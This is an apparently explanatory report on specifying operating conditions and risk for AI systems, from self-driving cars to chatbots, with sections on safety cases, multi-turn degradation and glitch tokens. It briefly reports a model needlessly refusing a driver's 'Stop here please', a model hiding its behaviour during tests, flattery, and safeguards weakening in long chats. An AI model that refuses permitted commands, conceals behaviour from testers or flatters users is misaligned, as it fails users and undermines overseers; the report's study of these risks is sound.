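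The software also never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, the same problem that SMIRK's developers called ghost braking. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision.

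The car was about 350 feet from Herzberg when it first detected her, which was enough room to stop. At 44 miles an hour, a car needs about 135 feet to stop within Uber's limits on how hard it brakes and how quickly the braking builds up.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

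Uber's specification set limits on place, speed and weather, but did not describe what people might do on the roads it covered. The software design did not account for people crossing between intersections, a common behaviour within those limits. Uber knew that people did this. Its operators reported occasionally meeting them, and their training prepared them for it. Uber had in effect drawn the system boundary around both the software and the operator, and relied on the operator to handle what the software could not.

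A complete list of behaviours may not have been necessary. If the software had kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, it might have predicted Herzberg's path without ever recognising her as a pedestrian. Uber made this change after the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so its estimate is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unexpected situations.

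### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. Developers could easily foresee this situation. In 2018, operators of Uber's test cars could note events of interest on a tablet, and the NTSB gave a stopped school bus as an example of such an event. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, offers driverless rides in cities where school buses run every school day.

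In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stay stopped for a school bus, CBT News reported. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases between August and early December. According to Good Morning America, bus cameras had recorded the cases and nobody had reported an injury. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, Education Week reported in January 2026.

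Waymo reported in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. These cars had begun to respond to the bus, unlike Uber's software, which never recognised that a person was crossing. The correct behaviour was much easier to state than that of a system that "reads handwritten digits", because a single sentence covers it.

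In the same passage, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If these features contributed to the early starts, two reasonable requirements conflicted and the software resolved the conflict wrongly. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a related argument from a panel of engineers, who noted that a car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. They called for a transparent hierarchy of rules that makes clear when safety overrides traffic law. Such a hierarchy would also settle whether a car may ever leave a stopped school bus early to let another vehicle through.

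Waymo updated the cars to fix the problem between November 5 and 17, 2025, and recalled 3,067 of them in December. By then, Austin officials had pointed to at least three incidents after the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The NTSB's own investigation, which covers an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, and similar ones, was still open in September.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the repair was adequate. According to the Reuters report *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry covers nearly three quarters of the company's cars, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March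 2026.

These counts do not show that the update made the cars worse, because the period after the update may have been longer and schools had begun to look for violations. The counts also leave out how often Waymo cars waited correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion about the repair.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The cars could still have a serious fault around stopped school buses, because these situations make up a small part of all driving and an average can look excellent even if the cars often fail in them.

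Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law. This would have narrowed the operational design domain by place and time, a limit that software can enforce with a map and a clock. However, school buses also stop elsewhere in the city, so the restriction would have prevented only some of the cars' encounters with them.

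This specification was much better than the one in Tempe, because the situation and the correct response were both known. That made violations easy to identify, and a bus camera could record them. But Waymo still had to get the software to follow the rule in every variation of the scene and then test whether the update had worked.

### Domains drawn from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain early in development, when they may have little data. They can state a range for each condition fairly easily, but it is harder to state how the conditions depend on one another, such as how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. In January 2026, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, where the Safety Net study was also done, proposed a way to derive both the ranges and the dependencies from recorded conditions. Their paper, *Defining Operational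 Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, calls the ranges a taxonomy and the dependencies an ontology.

Setting a separate range for each condition can allow too many combinations. A domain with speeds of up to 130 km/h and any rain up to a downpour also includes 130 km/h in a downpour. Drawing a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around the recorded conditions does not fully solve this. If the recorded points form a crescent, the hull also encloses its hollow, where there may be no data.

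Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped function around each recorded point. For a new condition x, point i contributes

αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2)

where dᵢ is the distance between x and that point, measured in widths of the bell. The contributions combine into a single score between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

Suppose x lies 1 width from one recorded point and 1.5 widths from another. These points contribute 0.61 and 0.32, giving a score of about 0.73. If the only recorded point were 3 widths away, the score would be 0.01. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use recorded conditions that they held back to set the threshold accordingly. If they know of conditions outside the domain, the method shrinks nearby bells until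 those conditions get a low score.

The method always gives the same domain for the same data and settings, whatever the order of the records. This should make it easier for a regulator to check than a neural network that detects unfamiliar inputs. The tests covered artificial examples and one case from aviation, so the method's value for road traffic has not yet been shown.

A domain drawn from past data inherits the gaps in those data. The method partly addresses this by excluding conditions far from every recorded point. If a car has never driven in fog, then fog is outside the domain, and the car should hand over control or stop. Gaps in the data therefore make the system more cautious, though they may also exclude conditions that the car could have handled.

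This answer works only for attributes that someone chose to record. If Uber had built such a domain from the speed, weather, light and location of its 50,000 trips, the Tempe crash would probably have fallen well inside it. A gap for pedestrians crossing between intersections would have appeared only if pedestrian behaviour had been one of the attributes. Setting the threshold with held-back records does not help, because those records lack the same attributes.

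Recorded trips also show where a car has driven, but not necessarily where it drives safely. Waymo's cars had repeatedly met stopped school buses in Austin, so a domain built from their trips could easily have included these encounters. Developers would need to label the encounters that went wrong and decide whether to exclude such situations from the domain or improve the software.

### Domains with probabilities

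Christensen and colleagues merge near-identical records, so a condition that occurred a thousand times affects the domain's shape no more than one that occurred once. This is sensible for deciding whether a condition belongs to the domain, but to estimate a failure rate, testers also need to know how often each condition occurs.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for each animal by these proportions.

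In a September 2026 report, Wiesbrock proposes adding such proportions to the written domain. This is difficult because conditions influence each other. If the probabilities of four road surfaces depend on five other attributes with four values each, a full table needs 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072 separate numbers, since the fourth probability in each row follows from the other three. In Wiesbrock's method, experts state only how common each value is overall and describe the dependencies with simple functions, such as a rule that temperatures are higher in summer. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities.

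Testers can draw random test cases from the finished model, calculate how many they need, and check whether the training data have the right proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling by applying it to obstacle detection on railway tracks.

The report also criticises tests that cover combinations of conditions without regard to how common they are, as SMIRK's 25 scenarios do. Even if Borg and colleagues had drawn their scenarios at random from real driving, passing all 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

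A probability model lets experts fill gaps in past data. They can include a situation that no sensor has recorded, such as a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, and estimate how often it occurs. Wiesbrock criticizes another statistical method for assuming that its training and validation data are complete and representative. But experts can also forget a situation, and their estimates for rare ones may be far off.

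A random sample may also miss rare situations. If a situation occurs in one trip out of 10,000, a sample of 3,000 trips has only about a 26% chance of including it. Testers can deliberately include many more examples and then weight the results, as with the dogs and cats, but only if the situation is in the model and they can estimate how often it occurs.

The engineers on the panel that Li and colleagues summarised recommended defining the operating limits early, without expecting anyone to list every situation in advance. They also recommended combining tests with data from real operation, monitoring while the vehicle drives, and a safe fallback. In Tempe, the fallback was an operator who was looking at a phone, so developers also have to specify and test the fallback.

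## General-purpose language models: assessing risk without a stated use

Developers offer general-purpose language models to almost anyone for almost any purpose. A risk assessment therefore cannot begin with a known task, such as driving, or with specific conditions of use, such as the road, the weather or the patient.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at such an assessment. It covered the hazards of offering OpenAI's Codex through an API, an interface that lets customers build a model into their own software. Codex, released in 2021, wrote computer code from descriptions in ordinary English, a narrower job than that of today's chatbots. (OpenAI has since reused the name for other products.)

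### Scoring the hazards of Codex

The team tested what Codex could do before assessing its risks. Safety engineers usually know a new product's abilities and typical failures from the start, but nobody yet knew them for Codex. The model handled short tasks involving two or three variables, struggled with four or more, and did badly when a program needed several separate parts.

The team then searched for hazards under headings such as applications, system design, security, law and economic effects. They rated each hazard's severity on a scale adapted from a US military standard.

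| Severity | Examples of harm |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", irreversible environmental damage |
| 2. Critical | Manipulation or discrimination that could put several people in hospital; serious errors affecting many people |
| 3. Major | Injury or serious error affecting a few people |
| 4. Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

The categories are rough. The team's definition of "direct harm" includes emotional injury, so on a literal reading an upsetting message could count as catastrophic.

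A letter from A (frequent) to E (improbable) stands for likelihood, and the number and letter together determine what the company should do. The published sample contains three hazards.

| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups use Codex to help build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
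| Codex suggests code that harms or favours particular groups | 2B: stop operations and fix at once | 2C: senior managers decide |
| Codex adds further defects to code that already has bugs | 2B: stop operations and fix at once | 2C: senior managers decide |

For the second and third hazards, one step in likelihood is the difference between an immediate stop and a management decision, but the team had no measurements to support its letter ratings. They estimated likelihoods from the ability tests, acknowledged that quantitative data were often unavailable, and said the size of each control's effect was an open question.

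The 2B score for biased code from Codex covers "all usages", so it applies to both a classroom exercise and a program that ranks loan applicants. How often Codex produces biased code depends on what people ask for, and the harm depends on what they do with the result. OpenAI could not know either before release, so better measurements of Codex would not have determined the score.

The team gave the weapons hazard an E because Codex could not write anything that complex, but warned that the risk could grow as the model improved. Coding models have improved greatly since, so the score would now be out of date even if people still used them for the same things.

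Codex was supposed to return code, which was one limit that software could check. The team proposed looking for outputs that contained no code, a sign that someone was using the model for open-ended conversation. Developers cannot apply that check to a general-purpose model, since conversation is one of its normal uses.

### One risk assessment per application

Khlaaf returned to the problem in 2023 and found that the Codex method's headings were too general to help assessors find hazards systematically, and that the method gave little guidance on covering many applications. Khlaaf proposed giving general-purpose models an operational design domain, an idea from automated driving, and divided it into five categories. The last column of the table shows an example from the paper, a program that looks for skin cancer in images.

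| Category | What assessors choose from | Skin cancer program |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 17 fields, such as law, finance and health | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who use the system, supply its data, check its work or are the subject of its decisions | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race and others | Race |
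| Assets | Data, computers, money, staff and others | Data |

The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups. Harm occurs when the program misses a cancer on darker skin. Khlaaf scores this 2B, which would stop the product under the Codex rules. The example ends there, but the developers might add images of darker skin or restrict the program to skin tones on which they have tested it. They would then score the hazard again, and repeat this process until no undesirable risk remained.

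Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended application, because the same fault can have different consequences in a clinic and in a bank. The precedent is type certification in aviation, in which regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. They have no standard procedure for approving "vehicles" in general. On this view, it is a mistake for a developer to start by trying to show that its model is safe for every conceivable task.

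The comparison works well for finished products but less well for the model itself. A company that sells a skin cancer program has one function to assess, whatever else the underlying model can do. A passenger cannot turn an aircraft into a submarine by asking, but a user can turn a writing assistant into a medical adviser by sending it a photograph of a mole. This creates the hazard in the table, which nobody will have recorded unless someone carried out a health assessment.

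Khlaaf's categories also restrict inputs less than a driving domain does. A driving domain can exclude heavy rain, which a sensor can detect, but the category "human health" allows anything a patient might write. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for finding hazards, though a long one, since Khlaaf asks assessors to consider how the categories interact. The main headings alone include 8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 6,384 combinations for each application.

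Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work, so the B in 2B is still a judgement. The likelihood bands can also be very wide. In another of the paper's examples, "occasional" covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. A fixed application at least gives testers a source of realistic test cases, such as a clinic's own patients.

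### Working back from the harm

Analysts can list the outcomes they want to prevent and work backwards, instead of listing uses. One such method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted for the sepsis alert. Analysts first name the losses, such as a death, and then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or too short. For Uber's car, they would have asked what happens if the brake command comes a second late, without having to list the kinds of people who might be crossing the road.

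STPA can reveal harm that arises when parts that each work properly interact. It can miss losses that the analysts didn't list and controllers that they left out of their diagram. It also needs commands to examine, and a language model on its own only produces text. Whether that text becomes a command to a brake or a message in a greeting card depends on a product that may not exist yet.

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI. Developers first describe the system and its setting, then replace the vague claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as terrorists using it to develop a biological weapon. After justifying their assumptions about the setting, they divide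 the system into parts. They argue that no part is likely to cause one of these outcomes alone, and then that the parts are unlikely to do so together. They can draw on four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it could not do so under the restrictions in place, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
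- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Developers can come close to ignoring a model's inputs only if the model is unable to cause serious harm. If it cannot help anyone build a weapon, for example, it hardly matters what people type. Developers test for this inability with proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that a model should be able to do if it has the dangerous ability. They also train the model on worked examples of these tasks, in case ordinary prompts don't reveal what it can do. Even so, Clymer and colleagues expect red teams, testers who act as attackers, to miss some routes to harm. For instance, users may later connect the model to software that makes it more capable. Developers therefore need a margin of safety, which shrinks as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

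Developers of such a system again have to deal with open-ended inputs. A trustworthiness argument relies on tests in many circumstances, and it can fail if real use differs from the tests or if a dangerous input is too rare to turn up in them. Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, 0.1% as an acceptable probability of catastrophe during one period of deployment. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 complete deployments without a catastrophe, so developers have to rely mostly on reasoning.

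In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for the most capable models start too late. These cases mostly rely on tests that found no serious problem in a finished model to show that it is safe to release. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The researchers also criticise the focus on catastrophe, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that flatters its users could do psychological harm well below that level. Feakins and colleagues add that it is still unclear which hazards such a safety case should cover.

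There is also little robust evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, although they favour the method, which the British nuclear industry adopted in 1965. They also warn that safety cases can become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

Developers of the most capable models usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, has thresholds for a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that these thresholds use ability as a stand-in for risk. They usually do not state an acceptable probability of harm, as aviation's one-in-a-billion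 requirement does.

Thresholds also leave out other conditions that harm depends on. One DeepMind threshold concerns models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Habli and colleagues observe that harm would also require a person with hostile intent and the necessary resources. Two models with the same score can therefore pose different risks, depending on who has access to them. Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

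Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release added 10% to the risk of the one before, eight releases would more than double the original risk.

### Dividing the work between developer and integrator

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety work, which examines a model's abilities apart from any application, from "downstream" work, which examines a system in its context of use. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines both in one safety case.

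Habli and colleagues accept that safety depends on context, but they think some behaviour is worrying in any context, such as a model hiding what it does during tests. They want high confidence that a model does not behave this way, whatever people later build with it, because a fault in the model could cause failures in every product that uses it. The integrator, the company that builds a product, assesses the remaining risks once it knows the setting, and also has to consider what happens when the system leaves that setting. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) divides the assessment in the same way for closed models in safety-critical products.

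*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested one such product, an open-source system called Talk2Drive. One program turns the driver's speech into text, a language model interprets the text, and the system runs a matching command to control the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models, with no car attached, and compared the models' choices with those of a simple keyword rule.

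| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds (language model only) | 105.1 seconds | 63% |

At 70 miles an hour, a car covers almost 190 feet during the shortest of these average delays and about two miles during the longest single delay. The agreement figures are less informative, because the keyword rule is not a reliable guide to the right answer. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rule's answer was to move to the left lane, and all four models gave the same answer, so this counted as agreement.

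In one case, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. A needless refusal is a nuisance in a chat window, but here it means the car does not stop, so abstaining is safe only if the product has a safe action to take next. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech program returned no text, but Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a command to change to the left lane.

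The researchers wanted to show that such failures exist. They did not try to estimate how common the failures are, and thirty commands would have been too few to do so. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, which they included because it was Talk2Drive's default.

An integrator could easily prevent the second failure with ordinary software that stops when the text is empty. The refusal is harder to prevent because it comes from the developer's training, over which the integrator has little or no control. The integrator can choose a different model, write instructions for it, test it with many more commands and monitor its outputs. Feakins and colleagues found it unclear how a safety monitor would work here. They also ask whether integrators will have duties under the EU AI Act for models whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

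### The case for release without a fixed use

Much of a general-purpose model's value comes from uses its developer did not plan. If every application needed an assessment first, companies would probably begin with the largest markets, and a volunteer who wanted to transcribe a village's old parish records might wait for years. Users also know their own needs better than a developer does, and they can often tell when an answer is wrong, for example because the code does not run. The Codex team recommended strict limits on use until they understood the hazards, but acknowledged that such limits would hold back harmless applications.

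People also find harmful uses that nobody planned, and the harm may fall on someone other than the user. For example, a programmer will notice that a program crashes, but a loan applicant cannot see the biased code behind a rejection. Khlaaf's proposal also allows new uses, as long as someone assesses each one before people depend on it.

The case for open release is therefore strongest when users can check the output and bear the consequences of mistakes themselves. It is much weaker when the output affects other people or takes effect before anyone can check it, as in a moving car. A developer could freely allow the first kind of use and require a separate assessment for the second. The developer would then depend on customers to follow its terms, an assumption that Clymer and colleagues say a safety case has to justify.

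### Unresolved questions of scope

Companies that want to divide the work properly have little guidance. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for the most capable general-purpose systems and listed the open problems, without proposing solutions. Risk management has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but they report that most organisations do not list misuses systematically. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, which suggests that organisations know what to do but are failing to do it. That seems too optimistic for a model with no stated use, because a list of its foreseeable misuses has no natural end.

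Standards tend to place decisions about scope and objectives at the start of a project, but a general-purpose system may change, or turn out to have new abilities, after its developer has made those decisions. Ziosi and colleagues ask how organisations should revise their objectives when each later step of the assessment can change them.

They think drawing boundaries conflicts more deeply with traditional risk management. One company may both develop a model and sell products based on it, and a customer who retrains the model and passes it on becomes a kind of developer too. There is no standard way to list everything a product depends on, or to say who is responsible for the connections between its parts. In a product like Talk2Drive, the speech program, the language model and the car could come from three companies. The speech program might return nothing when it detects no speech, the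 model might always pick one of the available commands, and the car might carry out any command it receives. Each could meet its own specification, and the car could still move left when the driver had asked it to move right.

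## Chatbots: long conversations and other inputs the tests left out

A company that builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model can at least state what the chatbot is for. Microsoft did so when it added chat to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists the intended uses: finding and summarising search results, narrowing a search with follow-up questions, and helping people write texts such as poems and letters. Before release, Microsoft also had red teams attack the underlying model, GPT-4, and then the chat function itself, while other testers looked for weaknesses without simulating attacks.

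At launch, users could continue a chat for as long as they liked. Each time a user writes, the software sends the model the new message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and some search results. As a chat goes on, more of this input is text that the model wrote itself, so one odd reply can influence all the later ones. The collision avoidance networks had a similar loop, since each advisory changed the positions in the next input.

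### Bing's session limits

GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, found an exchange with Bing's chatbot so unsettling that he could not sleep afterwards. A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft explained the problem in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested that this happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. A few people had chatted for two hours. Some users turned to Bing for entertainment, which Microsoft admitted it "didn't fully envision".

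Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft supported the limit in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* with data showing that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

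Tests can easily leave out a kind of input that makes up 1% of use. If testers ran 3,000 tests on shorter chats only and saw no failures, the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, compared with the 0.1% limit that the rule of three gives for a random sample of all chats. The 1% also understates how many chats were at risk, because 50 messages are about 25 turns and the trouble began at around 15. Microsoft wrote in April that it had learned about the problem during the preview, so its testers had either not run such long chats or not noticed the fault in them.

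The turn limit is one of the few limits on a chatbot's input that ordinary software can enforce, since a program only has to count turns. It doesn't restrict what people write in each one, and it cuts off harmless long chats. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a counter. It then raised the limit to 10 and later 15 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. By March 31, users had reported a limit of 20 turns per session and 200 per day (Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023)).

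### Safeguards in long conversations

Bing's long chats mostly produced odd or rude replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described a more dangerous problem. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as a crisis line. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might respond correctly when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

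OpenAI also gave an example of a danger that is hard to list in advance. Someone who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically writes that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The message mentions neither self-harm nor distress. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by showing curiosity.

OpenAI has since changed both the model and its inputs. According to an OpenAI figure reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The model could still fail up to one time in 20 in such conversations, though the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

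OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described new training that teaches ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry these signs from one conversation to another, so the model's input can now include information from earlier conversations. Without the notes, someone could describe a wish to hurt a colleague in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in the next, and nothing in the second chat would indicate a need for caution. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

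In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the increases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, so outsiders can't calculate how often ChatGPT still fails in these tests.

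### Tasks spread over several messages

Long chats differ from short ones in their topics and their users, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same task in one message and in several. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the facts one at a time.

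If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour.

A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers also put all the pieces into a single message, to check whether the new wording alone made the tasks harder. They ran each version ten times on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment.

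| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces, one per turn. When one message contained all the pieces, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so the wording explains little of the loss. On tasks with a definite right answer, the split version even gave the models an advantage, because they could try again after each new piece and the conversation ended as soon as one attempt was correct.

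The models' scores at the 90th percentile of the ten runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points, so a model could solve a task in one conversation and fail it in the next. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. Repeating earlier instructions helped only a little. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93 with the original instructions, 59 with one piece per turn, and 65 when each new message also repeated all the earlier pieces.

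Even short conversations can show the effect. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into two messages made results much less reliable. The users were simulated, however, and a real person might supply the missing facts together or object when an answer is obviously wrong. Laban and colleagues still expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated users always supplied all the necessary information in the end and never wandered off the subject.

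Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants. This makes the problem partly one of specification. When a request is incomplete, some users may want a rough answer at once, while others may prefer to be asked for the missing facts. Designers can specify which the system should do, but most tests with complete instructions don't cover this choice.

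Training can also remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a task spread over several messages as they would to the same task given in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The paper reports that even the most advanced models still did worse on tasks spread over several messages in May 2026.

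### Mixed results with newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models that Laban and colleagues tested, and later experiments have produced different results on how much of the problem remains. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) compared conversations in four domains with matched tasks given in a single message. Frontier models did worse when users clarified, rejected or revised something, and the loss could persist or grow as the dialogue continued. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reworded 750 questions as series of clues. For some systems, much of the loss came from the rewording, before any conversation had begun.

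*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models use the right evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 was nearly stable, using the right evidence at all three stages tested in 76 of 100 cases, while open models degraded much more. But in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real threads of patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 two turns later. This comparison had no single-message control, so it can't rule out that patients' later questions are simply harder. The results suggest that a limit on the number of turns would be a crude specification, because what happens in those turns matters at least as much as how many there are.

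### Glitch tokens

A single word can also be an input that training hardly covered. Before a language model processes a message, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers usually build this list before training the model, by starting with tiny pieces of text and repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample. They often train the model on different text. The model stores a row of numbers for each token, but it learns how to use a token only if that token appears in the training text. A string that was common in the sample but nearly absent from the training text becomes a "glitch token". The model accepts it but has learned almost nothing about it, and may reply with nonsense or something unrelated.

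Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. (The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a well-known example.) They picked out the 2% of tokens whose stored numbers looked least trained. They then prompted the model to repeat each one, as it would any normal token, and counted the token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

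Their results support the explanation that the two sets of text did not match.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Built from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX's, with different training text | 178 of 993 |

Some glitch tokens have trivial origins. StarCoder2, a model for computer code, has several long ones that come from one document about the maximum length of names in the Java programming language.

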